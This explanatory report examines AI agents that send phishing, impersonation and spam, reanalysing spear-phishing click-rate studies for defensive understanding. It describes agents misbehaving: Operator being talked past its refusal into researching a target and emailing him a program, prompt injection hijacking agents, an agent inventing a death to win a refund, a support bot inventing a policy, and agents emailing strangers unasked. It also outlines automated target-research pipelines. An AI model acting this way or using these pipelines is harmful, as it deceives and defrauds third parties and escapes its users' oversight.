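# Phishing, impersonation and spam sent by AI agents

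## The basic ideas: phishing, impersonation, spam and AI agents

Phishing, impersonation and spam are three ways of misusing messages, and all of them predate the AI systems that can now carry them out. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser or an email account, which takes many steps towards a goal without a person doing each one. An agent with an email account can look up a stranger's address, write to the stranger and answer the reply. This ability is as useful to fraudsters as it is to people delegating tedious tasks, and it can bother strangers even when nobody means any harm.

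### The harms and where they part

Phishing means sending a message that falsely appears trustworthy to get the recipient to give up information, money or access. A typical case is an email that seems to come from an employer's file-sharing service and asks the reader to reset a password on a page the sender controls. The *phishing* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects eight official definitions, all of which describe attempts to get information. Everyday use is broader and also covers fake invoices sent to get money.

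Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient with facts about that person. For example, a historian of medicine might get an invitation to speak at a conference on the history of medicine from an organiser who does not exist. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, contrasts this with generic phishing, where one message goes to many people. It cites a study by the security firm Barracuda Networks that found spear phishing made up only 0.1% of phishing emails but linked it to 66% of data breaches.

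Phishing is one form of social engineering, which means getting past a safeguard by manipulating people instead of breaking software. A man who phones a help desk, gives a colleague's name and talks the clerk into resetting a password has used social engineering without sending a message. In one of the definitions in NIST's *social engineering* entry, the deceiver first associates with the victim to gain trust, which takes a conversation and not just a single email.

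Impersonation means presenting a message as coming from a person, institution or kind of sender that did not send it. If someone other than a child's parent emails a school in the parent's name to excuse the child from sport, that is impersonation. The email doesn't seek money or a password, and a single email isn't spam. "Kind of sender" covers a machine that passes for a human. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for an early agent that worked in a web browser, includes usage rules that list scams, spam and impersonation separately. The rules also forbid users from misleading people about the extent to which they are dealing with an agent.

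Spam is unsolicited messages sent in bulk, whether or not they deceive. Spamhaus, an organisation whose blocklists help to filter email for billions of people, says spam is "about consent, not content". A newsletter that the reader signed up for is not spam, because it was requested, nor is a first enquiry to a business, because it is not sent in bulk.

A thank-you note can be spam. In December 2025 the organisers of AI Village, a public experiment in which a group of AI agents work on shared goals, told their agents to do random acts of kindness. *Do random acts of kindness!* (AI Digest, 2025), the project's own account, reports that the agents sent hundreds of emails of appreciation to software developers and educators. The programmer Dan Abramov complained that spamming people is not a kindness. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, answered "Stop." *How Rob Pike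 got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the note sent to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the language Go. Pike was furious even though the note was not deceptive. It bore the name of the model Claude Opus 4.5 and included a notice that the reader was interacting with an AI system.

These notes also don't fit neatly into the older definition of bulk email. Spamhaus defines bulk by substantively identical content, and its technical definition adds that the recipient's identity must be irrelevant to the message. The email to Pike described his career, from Go to the books he wrote with Brian Kernighan, and would have made no sense to another recipient. On a strict reading it was not spam, although hundreds of similar emails went out in the same week. A language model can easily word every copy differently, so identical wording is no longer a good sign of a mass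 mailing, though quantity and lack of consent still are.

### One errand, from instruction to reply

Suppose a householder tells an agent to find a nearby plumber and ask what it would cost to replace a kitchen tap. The language model at the centre of the agent can only produce output such as text, so the company that runs the agent surrounds the model with software that treats certain outputs as commands, known as tool calls. The model first outputs a tool call that names the search tool and the words to look for. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model processes next. The model then uses further tool calls to open a plumber's website, where it finds an address, and to place a draft enquiry in the householder's email account. Some agents reach the account through a direct software connection. Operator instead worked from pictures of the screen and moved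 a cursor, much as a person would.

Before the email goes out, the agent may have to stop and get its user's consent, which is called an approval step. In an example from OpenAI, a user tells Operator to email somebody and request a password reset, and Operator drafts the email, then asks whether to send it. If the householder approves the email to the plumber, the agent sends it with one more tool call. When the plumber replies the next morning with a question about the pipes, the software feeds the reply to the model, and the agent either answers or asks the householder. A chatbot would have written the draft and left the householder to send it and handle the reply.

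There is no settled definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent products and included only systems with four properties. The errand of emailing a plumber requires all four. The agent works with little supervision (autonomy). It breaks a broad goal into smaller ones (goal complexity), for which the index required at least three tool calls without help. It changes something outside the conversation (environmental interaction), in this case by sending a message to the plumber's inbox. It can also do other kinds of tasks, such as booking a restaurant (generality).

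Staufer and colleagues classify an agent's autonomy by what the user still has to do. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs everything. As autonomy increases, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant, an approver and finally an observer. For example, a user who confirms each email is an approver, while one who finds out afterwards what the agent wrote is an observer. The browser-based agents in the index work at these top two levels.

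### The parties to an agent's message

The plumber's email involves at least five roles. The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here the householder. The developer of the model trained the language model. The company running the agent built or operates the software around the model. It is often a different firm from the developer, since almost all the products in the index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The owner of the sending account holds the address that the plumber sees. The plumber is the third party, someone the agent writes to who is not its user and did not choose to deal with it.

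One party can fill several roles. The householder is both user and account owner. In AI Village, a nonprofit called Sage filled even more roles. It ran the agents, set their goal and gave each a Google Workspace account. Anthropic had developed the model that wrote to Pike but had no part in the experiment. Willison saw several comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which he attributed to the signature naming the model. He also realized that taking the accounts away would not have been enough, because an agent with free use of a browser could register for webmail elsewhere. The owner of the sending account may then be hard to identify.

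Control is split further in business software such as HubSpot's, a platform on which other companies set up their own agents. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product, in which HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the business that deploys the agent cannot inspect its model. Third parties may not learn that an agent is involved. The researchers found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 products. They worked from public documents and did not test the agents' behaviour, so some of the 21 may disclose it anyway.

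### Three routes to a harmful message

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by whether the user, the model or the website was "misaligned", roughly meaning the source of the trouble. Harmful messages can be sorted the same way. The user may order the harm, as when a fraudster has an agent write to pensioners in a bank's name. The agent may choose it while pursuing another goal, as when an agent told to get a refund invents a death in the family. Or an outsider may hijack the agent, typically by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

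How an agent should respond to a harmful instruction depends on where the instruction comes from. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate smartphones, distinguishes misuse from prompt injection. In misuse, the harmful task comes from the user, and the question is whether the agent should refuse it. In prompt injection, the instruction comes from something like a product description or an incoming message, and the agent should resist it and carry on with the user's task. An agent could be good at refusing harmful tasks from users but poor at resisting injected instructions, or the reverse.

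Hijacking is possible because a language model receives both the householder's instruction and the plumber's reply as input, and nothing guarantees that it will treat the first as an order and the second as information. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this failure "instruction boundary collapse". Their survey divides threats to agents by origin into flaws within the agent, attacks from outside and trouble that arises through interaction. A separate part covers people who use agents as weapons.

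Harm that the agent itself chooses is the hardest route to define. OpenAI calls its category "model mistakes", and its examples are mostly blunders. In a trial of 100 typical tasks with the safeguards off, Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five of these were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email sent to the wrong recipient. The invented bereavement differs from a misdirected email because it gets its result by deceiving someone. Saying that an agent "chose" to lie means only that its output included a lie that neither the user nor an outsider had asked for. Staufer and colleagues likewise use "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, without making any claim about human-like intentions.

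The thank-you emails also fit this route, though imperfectly. Sage asked for acts of kindness and never mentioned email, but its instruction partly shaped the choice to send them. It asked for as many acts as possible and counted only those whose recipients confirmed that they appreciated them, which rewards contacting many people.

### What a click rate counts

Much of the evidence on phishing comes as a click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a test phishing message. Researchers or employers send a harmless imitation, record who follows the link and usually show those people a page of advice. Czybik and colleagues did this with the staff of a German university. They state that they count clicks as a share of delivered emails, and their 4.1% for a generic message matches that method (79 clicks on 1,918 delivered copies). But their headline figure of 10.0% for emails personalised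 by language models is 330 clicks out of 3,310 emails sent. Only 3,177 of these arrived, so the rate by their stated method would be 10.4%. The difference is small, but it is a reason to check how reported click rates were calculated.

A click is also an early step in an attack. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 192,840 test emails that a large research university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.47% of them. In tests that also recorded whether people submitted login details, 2.99% did. The two rates cover different sets of campaigns, so their ratio isn't meaningful, but the gap is wide. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a company phishing study, employees failed the test only if they submitted login details. Even that measure may overstate the damage, because some employees may have typed nonsense,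 and neither the researchers nor the company kept what they typed.

Click rates depend on how the test is run. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a click rate of 54% for fully automated spear phishing, more than five times the figure from the German university. That study split 101 participants into four small groups. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and its researchers used modest models on their own hardware. Because the tests differed in so many ways, the two results neither contradict each other nor show a trend. A researcher at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests*, warned companies that they can get "any result you want" by changing the emails.

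Recipients also differ in how likely they are to click. Hydari and colleagues found that employees who had clicked in one test clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. A click rate is therefore most informative within a single experiment, when similar people receive different messages under the same conditions.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 191,561 complaints about phishing or spoofing in 2025, more than about any other crime, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Yet phishing was not among the ten costliest crimes IC3 listed for the year, the tenth of which cost $282 million. Government impersonation, listed separately, cost $797.9 million. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster often poses as an executive or supplier to divert a payment, cost $3 billion. Phishing losses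 probably look smaller partly because a phishing email that leads to a bigger theft may be counted as the theft. But a false request for payment can also succeed without a link, and a test that counts clicks would not record it.

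## What changes when the system sends the message itself

To divert a company's payment to a supplier, a fraudster has to find out who pays the invoices, learn how the supplier usually writes, pick an address to write from, write the email and answer the clerk's questions. A chatbot helps only with the wording, while an agent can do all of it. The work may go faster, but the bigger change is that nobody is present at the steps where a person might have noticed something and stopped.

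### A campaign step by step

The table shows the stages of a message campaign, honest or fraudulent, from choosing recipients to changing tactics. The agent in each stage has no approval step.

| Step | With a chatbot | With an agent | Human check that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose recipients | The user picks them | The agent picks them from a search or a contact list | Deciding that this stranger should get a message at all |
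| Gather facts | The user looks them up | The agent searches the web and the user's files | Noticing that a fact is wrong or private |
| Write | The chatbot drafts and the user edits | The agent drafts | Reading the text |
| Choose a sending account | The user decides | The agent uses the account it has, or opens one | Deciding in whose name the message goes out |
| Send | The user presses the button | The agent does | The last moment to stop |
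| Read replies | The user reads them | The agent processes them | Seeing that the recipient is confused or upset |
| Follow up | The user asks for another draft | The agent answers | A pause between messages |
| Change tactics | The user judges what works | The agent adjusts to the replies | Asking whether a method that works is acceptable |

Real products don't fit neatly into these columns. Many chatbots search the web, so they already gather some of the facts, and an agent with an approval step lets its user review the draft before it is sent.

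Willison reconstructed the AI Village email to Rob Pike from the project's public logs. At 18:37 on Christmas Day, the agent recorded that it had found Pike's address in the public history of the Go project's code. By 18:43 it had typed a subject line and six paragraphs and clicked send. It had written to Guido van Rossum a quarter of an hour earlier, and immediately after emailing Pike it listed candidates for the next email. The agent confirmed that the count of sent emails had gone from 58 to 59, but it recorded no check of whether Pike would want the email. Willison expects agents to make mistakes, but he objects to letting them write to strangers without human review.

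One instruction can start an agent on most of the steps in a phishing attack. Symantec's *AI: Advent of Agents Opens New Possibilities for Attackers* (2025) describes a test in which the security firm's researchers asked OpenAI's Operator to find out who held a particular job at their company, get his email address, write a small program that collects information about a computer, and email it to him with a convincing pretext. Operator first declined, saying this involved unsolicited email, but went ahead when the researchers told it that the target had agreed. His address was not public, so Operator inferred it from colleagues' addresses. The researchers supplied a new email account for sending the message, with the display name "IT Support".

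### What the missing person would have noticed

A user who copies a chatbot's draft into an email has a chance to read it before sending, but when an agent sends the email itself, the recipient may be the first person to read it. This matters for ordinary mistakes as well as fraud, because an agent that has misunderstood a request will send a message based on that misunderstanding.

An agent can also use each reply to shape its next message. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists memory and the ability to adjust tactics during an exchange among the reasons agents can run fraud faster and at larger scale than people. The same abilities can cause harm even when nobody intends fraud. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent told to reduce customer cancellations. It finds that pushy, guilt-laden follow-ups work, and escalates until it is harassing the customers.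 An employee doing the same job by hand would also learn that guilt works, but only by reading the customers' replies.

A message sent from the user's own account has credibility that a stranger would have to fake. An email from a real company account passes sender authentication, the technical checks that a message really comes from the internet domain it names. It can also continue an existing conversation and mention facts from the mailbox. Checking the sender's address, the usual advice, doesn't help because the address is correct. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible attack in which malware searches a victim's contacts for people who take orders from the victim and writes to them in the victim's style. The researchers did not build this attack.

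An official channel can mislead people without an attacker. "Sam", the AI support agent for the coding tool Cursor, told customers that a login fault was a deliberate one-device policy. No such policy existed, but customers took the answer as official because it came from the company's support address. Some reported cancelling their subscriptions.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents, including the Cursor case, by how much the system did between one point of human involvement and the next. In 60 of them, somebody could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of those 60 involved high autonomy. At one financial firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request worded as routine administration, and the firm's log recorded the export only after the data had left.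 The person harmed may have had nothing to do with the agent. In one case, an agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place. The incidents come from databases that collect what journalists and others report, so they show what forms failures take but can't be used to estimate how common they are. An email is also hard to undo, because a correction reaches the recipient only after the original has, and possibly after money has been transferred.

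An approval step would restore some of the lost checks, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can be missing for the one operation that matters, or that users can start pressing yes out of habit.

### A bank notice requested in three ways

Even a well-trained model can't reliably refuse to write phishing messages, because the text often contains nothing to refuse. *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay from AI Snake Oil, says that "phishing emails are just regular emails". The malicious part is usually the attachment or the page behind the link, which the model drafting the email never receives. To avoid all phishing, a model would have to refuse to write any emails, including honest marketing.

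Long frauds are even harder to spot. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an intimate relationship by text over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. The early messages are friendly and supportive, and the safety filters the researchers tried flagged none of the conversations. People who design safety tests also have to distinguish a request's intent from its topic and wording. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) keeps the underlying task fixed and varies only the intent behind the request, from benign through ambiguous to malicious. Otherwise, a model that only reacts to alarming topics or wording might appear to respond to intent.

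A bank employee and a fraudster could ask a chatbot, in the same words, for a short notice telling the bank's customers to confirm their contact details by Friday using a link. The chatbot has only the request and perhaps some earlier conversation to judge by, and the user can add the link afterwards. If the chatbot refuses, it fails the employee, but if it complies, it may be helping the fraudster.

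Now suppose the request goes to an agent working inside the real bank's email account. The agent can compare the notice with earlier ones in the sent folder, check that the recipients are on the customer list and open the link to see whether it leads to the bank's own site. If everything checks out, the agent has better grounds for sending the notice than the chatbot had for writing it. If the instruction came from an incoming email, or the link leads somewhere else, the agent has reason to stop. A mistake here is also more dangerous, because a false notice would go out from the bank's real address.

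The third agent works from an account with an empty mailbox, which somebody registered that morning or the agent registered itself. The display name is the bank's but the domain is not, the recipients come from a list of unknown origin, and the linked page asks for a password. These signs don't prove fraud, because a security team running an authorised phishing exercise on its own staff could produce several of them. But the agent has far more evidence for refusing than the chatbot had, and it is reasonable to expect it to stop and ask.

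Agents do not always use such evidence. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 600 office tasks in which each screen is harmless and only the combination is dangerous. In one, the user asks for a spa booking for a client. According to the client's record, she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and a different page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. General-purpose models other than those from Anthropic and OpenAI carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, they did so in 1.1% to 22%.

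The agents had almost always opened the decisive page. One DeepSeek model wrote out the conflict in its reasoning before more than 80% of its harmful confirmations. The Anthropic and OpenAI models did the harm in at most 3.6% of runs, although three of the five configurations tested achieved this partly by leaving much of the harmless work undone. None of these tasks was phishing, but the bank notice has the same structure because its danger comes from combining the account, the recipients and the link.

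Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLAWSAFETY* that safety training carries over poorly from chatbots to agents, so good behaviour in a chat window is weak reassurance about a system that sends messages itself. In Symantec's test, Operator was working with a new account and a made-up sender, yet it didn't ask for proof that the target had agreed. The target was a member of the research team, so the claim that they had agreed may well have been true, but Operator had no way to tell.

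A fraudster can also withhold from the model any context that would reveal the fraud, but the company running the agent may still have it. AI Snake Oil argues that reviewing an account with hundreds of requests is far easier than judging each request alone, and an agent's account records actions as well as words.

### A simple model of the loss

The effect of autonomy on fraud losses is easier to discuss with the parts separated:

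expected loss = messages sent × share delivered × share who comply × loss per victim

"Share who comply" is the share of recipients who do what the fraudster wants. All the numbers in the next table are invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Invented campaign | Messages | Delivered | Comply | Loss per victim | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic mailing with ordinary software | 100,000 | 50% | 0.1% | $200 | $10,000 |
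| The same mailing, ten times larger | 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.1% | $200 | $40,000 |
| Research and conversation by a person | 100 | 80% | 5% | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Research and conversation by an agent | 10,000 | 80% | 5% | $5,000 | $2,000,000 |
| The same by a clumsier agent | 10,000 | 40% | 1% | $5,000 | $200,000 |

Enlarging the generic mailing does fairly little, because filters catch more of it and it never needed an agent. The campaign run by a person stays at 100 messages because somebody has to do the reading and talking. If an agent takes over that work and writes to 10,000 people, the loss rises a hundredfold even if the messages are no better. If the agent's messages reach the inbox half as often and persuade a fifth as many of the people who receive them, the loss is still ten times what the person would cause.

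When an agent sends the messages itself, more or fewer of them may be delivered. New accounts tend to get blocked, and agents get addresses wrong. AI Village, quoted by Willison, admits that its agents invented most of the addresses for about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. A hijacked agent in a real company account has neither problem. Each victim can also lose more if patient conversation persuades them to pay several times.

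Published risk models have much the same structure. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers by attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Across nine kinds of cyberattack, they found that AI raised both the quantity and quality of attacks, with no single factor responsible for most of the increase. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The experts they consulted on one scenario disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

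*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models the theft of login details through phishing. It assumes that AI adds attempts equal to 20% of the existing volume and that 12% of these extra attempts succeed, and it estimates $19.2 billion in AI-enabled harm. The 20% figure is doubtful because, as the paper acknowledges, volume may come to depend on what AI can do rather than on the number of attackers, and a fixed percentage would then be the wrong model.

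The formula counts only losses from people who comply, so the AI Village thank-you notes score zero, though they plainly took up their recipients' time and tried their patience. It also treats the supply of victims as unlimited, when people who get ten elaborate approaches a week would presumably grow warier.

### Different in kind or only in amount

Bulk-mail software has sent millions of messages without human attention for decades, and organised fraud has made even conversation routine work, so a sceptic can fairly ask what AI agents change. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked and forced to work. The workers followed playbooks under strict quotas, and one described copying and pasting scripted dialogue. Another recalled that a ready-made fake investment site cost a little over $200. Drawing on OpenAI's reports of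 misuse, *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) similarly describes criminals adding AI to old phishing methods, and it places the immediate danger more in scale and credibility than in full autonomy.

Software automated the cheap part of the scam, which is sending the first email. Herley (2012) observed in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that the first email of an advance-fee scam costs almost nothing per recipient, while corresponding with those who answer is slow and expensive. The absurd story therefore helps the scammer by driving away sceptics who would waste his time and back out before paying.

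Herley gives the condition for profit. Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the net gain from each of them and *C* the cost of an attempt that fails. Pursuing everyone pays only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of the people a scammer talks to would pay, he profits only when the gain from each victim is more than 99 times the cost of a failed conversation. If, to use invented figures, a victim yields $1,000 and a failed conversation costs $50 in labour, more than about 4.8% of the people he talks to have to pay. If an agent reduces the cost to $1, he needs only about 0.1%. He then no longer has to repel sceptics, so he can use a believable opening.

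*LLMs and Phishing* (Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, Schneier on Security, 2023) argued early that the work of persuading people limited scams, and that language models were about to remove that limit. The scam compounds fit this argument better than they fit the objection. In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building. The gangs screened targets early because each relationship took so much time. They had organised the conversations thoroughly, but they still had to house and guard people to conduct them.

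If AI agents can hold conversations with little human effort, attackers could also give individual attention to people they now ignore. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) explains that most people never face an attack that takes individual effort because the attacker has to find victims worth well above the average, and there are few of them. Carlini and colleagues describe the same limit as a choice between tailoring attacks to a few people and sending generic ones to many, and argue that language models could let attackers tailor attacks to many people. In the Complex Systems episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar, a software engineer, warns that listeners who feel safe because they would never fall for a Nigerian prince scam should expect more sophisticated cons.

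How much an agent changes depends on the fraud. For a generic bank notice sent to a million addresses, the sceptic is right that an agent adds little. For fraud that needs research and conversation, agents first increase the amount, but a large enough fall in cost also exposes people whom nobody would have bothered to deceive before. Another change looks like one of kind, because agents need no compound and leave fewer witnesses. Police can raid a compound full of workers, and the workers can escape and describe what they saw, as they did to Gressel and colleagues.

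The best evidence would be the full cost of a completed fraud, including failed conversations and human supervision, rather than the cost of a single email. Experiments could assign similar recipients to a person with mailing software, a person with a chatbot and an agent working alone, and compare how many attempts each completes for the same money. Crime figures could also help. If autonomy only adds volume, reports of crude mass messages should rise, while elaborate frauds should keep reaching much the same kinds of people. If it removes the old limit, elaborate frauds should spread to people with modest savings, and gangs should need fewer workers for each victim.

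Neither pattern will necessarily appear soon, because conversation may not be the only bottleneck. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* reports that agents still struggle to maintain convincing personas, respond quickly and gain access to the means of delivery. Herley noted that thieves who steal bank passwords by the million still have to recruit people to move the money. If the difficulty of moving money limits fraud, cheaper conversation will raise losses by much less than in the invented figures.

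## Finding targets and writing tailored phishing emails

Spear phishing used to be rare because someone had to research each target before writing. Language models can now do that research too, starting from only an email address. When Czybik and colleagues tried this on the staff of a German university, about one in ten recipients clicked. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, more than half of the volunteers who got tailored emails clicked. Most of that difference probably comes from how the two teams set up their tests, and both click rates need some recalculation before readers can conclude much from them about real attacks.

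### From an address to an email

Czybik and colleagues built a system that enters the target's email address into a search engine and downloads the text of the first five results. A language model keeps only what concerns the owner of the address from each page, since a staff page may list dozens of people. Another model combines what is left into a profile of the person's job, interests, affiliations and preferred language. The researchers had invented a dozen senders connected with conferences, training courses, exchange programmes and the like, and a model picks the one most likely to appeal to the person in the profile. A last model writes the email in that sender's name, with a place for the link.

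This is closer to a fixed sequence of steps than to an agent, because no model in it decides what to do next. The tool in the smaller study is closer to an agent. According to Heiding and colleagues, its research model ran its own searches, opened pages and stopped once it had found enough, usually after two to five sources. The tool then wrote the email, sent it and recorded any click. Most models refused when openly asked to write a phishing email, but none refused to research a target.

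Attackers also need email addresses. The German team collected them from staff directories and department websites, then guessed more by combining common names and checked the guesses with a search engine. Xu and colleagues describe a system of cooperating agents, built by Kim and colleagues in 2025, that collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%. Pseudonyms may also offer less protection than they used to. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that agents with web search could identify the owners of public profiles on their own. Researchers had removed identifying links and usernames from the profiles but left in employers, interests and the names of acquaintances. People who deliberately hide their identity may be harder to find than the owners of these profiles.

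Language models could already draft tailored phishing emails at low cost in 2023. That year, in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell generated emails to British members of parliament from public facts about them and put the cost of 1,000 emails at $10. He did not send the emails, so the study did not test whether they would work.

Mistakes can happen at every step, most obviously by researching the wrong person. The German system gave extra weight to pages that contained the exact address, yet some of its profiles still combined details about people with similar names. Heiding and colleagues graded their tool's research and found it correct and sufficient for 88% of targets, correct but insufficient for 8%, and about the wrong person for 4%. These percentages fit 45, 4 and 2 people out of 51. The volunteers had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field,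 which makes someone with a common name much easier to identify, so a fraudster who starts with only an address should expect more mix-ups.

Small models also sometimes fail to follow simple instructions. When Czybik and colleagues tested ten models on choosing a sender for 100 profiles, the share of valid answers ranged from 9% to 100%. Before the experiment, they read all of the several thousand emails and removed only four as inappropriate. They attributed these four to hallucination, meaning that a model had made something up. A fraudster who skips this check would also miss emails that are silly but harmless.

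### The test on 7,741 university staff

The experiment was part of TU Braunschweig's compulsory phishing training. A web search found public information about 4,010 of the university's 7,741 employees. Most of these 4,010 got an email tailored by the models. The researchers picked 100 of the 4,010 at random to get emails tailored by hand, and set aside another 600 to get generic messages. The other 3,731 employees got generic messages because the search found no public information about them.

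| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Published rate | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by models | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Tailored by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

A senior researcher with experience in phishing wrote the 100 emails by hand, spending at most five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The researcher had the same information and list of invented senders as the models, but the hand-written emails drew more than twice as many clicks. Only 99 were delivered, so the true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the models' 10.4%. So the information was good enough to produce much better emails than the models wrote.

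Czybik and colleagues used small models that they could run on their own hardware, partly for privacy and partly because a careful criminal might do the same. In a small trial with consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles. They therefore call their result a lower bound for automated attacks and treat the hand-written emails as an upper bound. The lower bound is reasonable, but the hand-written emails aren't an upper bound, because a stronger model with no time limit could do better than a person who has to stop after seven minutes.

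A week before the first phishing email, all staff received a message that announced the exercise without giving its dates, linked to training material and told them to delete anything suspicious. Unwarned staff would probably have clicked more often, since an earlier study by Baillon and colleagues, which the researchers cite, found more clicks among people who had received no warning.

The university also exempted the sending server from its spam filter. In a separate test, the commercial filter flagged 1 of 3,949 emails, so the exemption can't have changed much, at least for this filter and for emails from fresh domains. The emails would have been easier to detect for a filter that had seen the whole campaign, because the same few sender names kept coming back. Heiding and colleagues got no exemption, and filters blocked none of their AI-written emails, though they did block some of the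 crude scam emails that the team had copied for its comparison group.

### How much of the gap comes from tailoring

According to the paper's abstract, spear phishing with language models "almost triples the click rate compared to generic phishing strategies". Elsewhere, the paper gives the ratio as 2.74. BIFOLD, one of the institutes involved, wrote "three times as effective" at the top of its press release, *AI Goes Phishing*, and 2.4 times further down.

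Part of the confusion arises because the 10.0% click rate is a share of emails sent, not delivered. One of the paper's tables also lists the 3,310 sent emails as delivered. Correcting this raises the models' click rate slightly. The ratio of 2.74 includes the hand-written emails as spear phishing (354 clicks on 3,276 delivered emails, against 144 on 3,653). Without them, the ratio is 2.6.

A larger problem is that everyone who got a tailored email had left traces on the web, while 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people who had not. The 600 employees set aside earlier allow a fairer comparison. The next table combines the two generic messages and sorts recipients by the length of the profile the system wrote about them.

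| Recipients | Clicks on emails tailored by models | Clicks on generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Short profile | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium profile | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long profile | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| No public information | none sent | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) |

Among people with public information about them, generic emails got 32 clicks on 547 deliveries, or 5.9%. Against that baseline, tailoring by models raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. The 95% interval is wide, from about 1.2 to 2.5, because 32 clicks is a small number. Tailoring very likely helped, but the interval excludes the claim that it "almost triples" the click rate.

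Even the ratio of 1.8 may not be due to tailoring alone. The generic emails were a demand to change a password and an invitation to a staff survey, while the tailored ones were mostly about conferences, seminars and collaborations. Some academics may be more likely to click on a conference invitation than a password reset, even if neither is tailored. The password message also closely resembled ones from earlier exercises, which had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0% in 2024. If the training had taught staff to spot that kind of email, it would have lowered the generic click rate and made tailoring look more effective. BIFOLD argues that the warning, the training and the modest models all suggest a larger true effect. That is plausible for the click rates, but the warning and the training could have either raised or lowered the ratio between them. Sending some staff an untailored conference invitation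 would have helped to separate the effect of tailoring from that of the topic.

Surprisingly, people with long profiles (the table's third row) clicked on tailored emails only half as often as people in the other two groups, and hardly more often than they clicked on generic ones. Czybik and colleagues think this is because a model given a page of facts, rather than just three, tends to paraphrase, drift off the subject and write an email that could be for anybody in the field. They compared the wording at each stage and found some support for this. In the long-profile group, 70% of emails shared almost none of their most frequent words with the profile, compared with 62% and 65% in the other two.

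Those differences look too small to halve a click rate. The emails used 17% of the words in long profiles and 18% of the words in the rest. The groups also reflect how much the model wrote about a person, not how much the web contains, and a profile can be long because it mixes up two people. The recipients may also differ. A professor with a long publication list often gets fake conference invitations and may delete them unread. The generic emails don't rule this out, because neither of them was a conference invitation. Giving the models a few selected facts about the same professors would show whether the vagueness or the recipients caused the lower click rate.

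### Why the volunteers clicked so often

Heiding and colleagues sent their emails in 2024 and published a preprint that year; the journal version is dated June 2026. They randomly divided 101 people into four groups. The first group received an ordinary scam email, the second received an email written by human experts, and the third received emails that the tool had researched and written alone. The fourth received emails from the tool that two of the researchers could correct before sending. The paper gives the experts' count as 13 of 24, and the other counts below are calculated from its percentages. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, which are standard for small samples.

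| Group | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Full automation | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Automation with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

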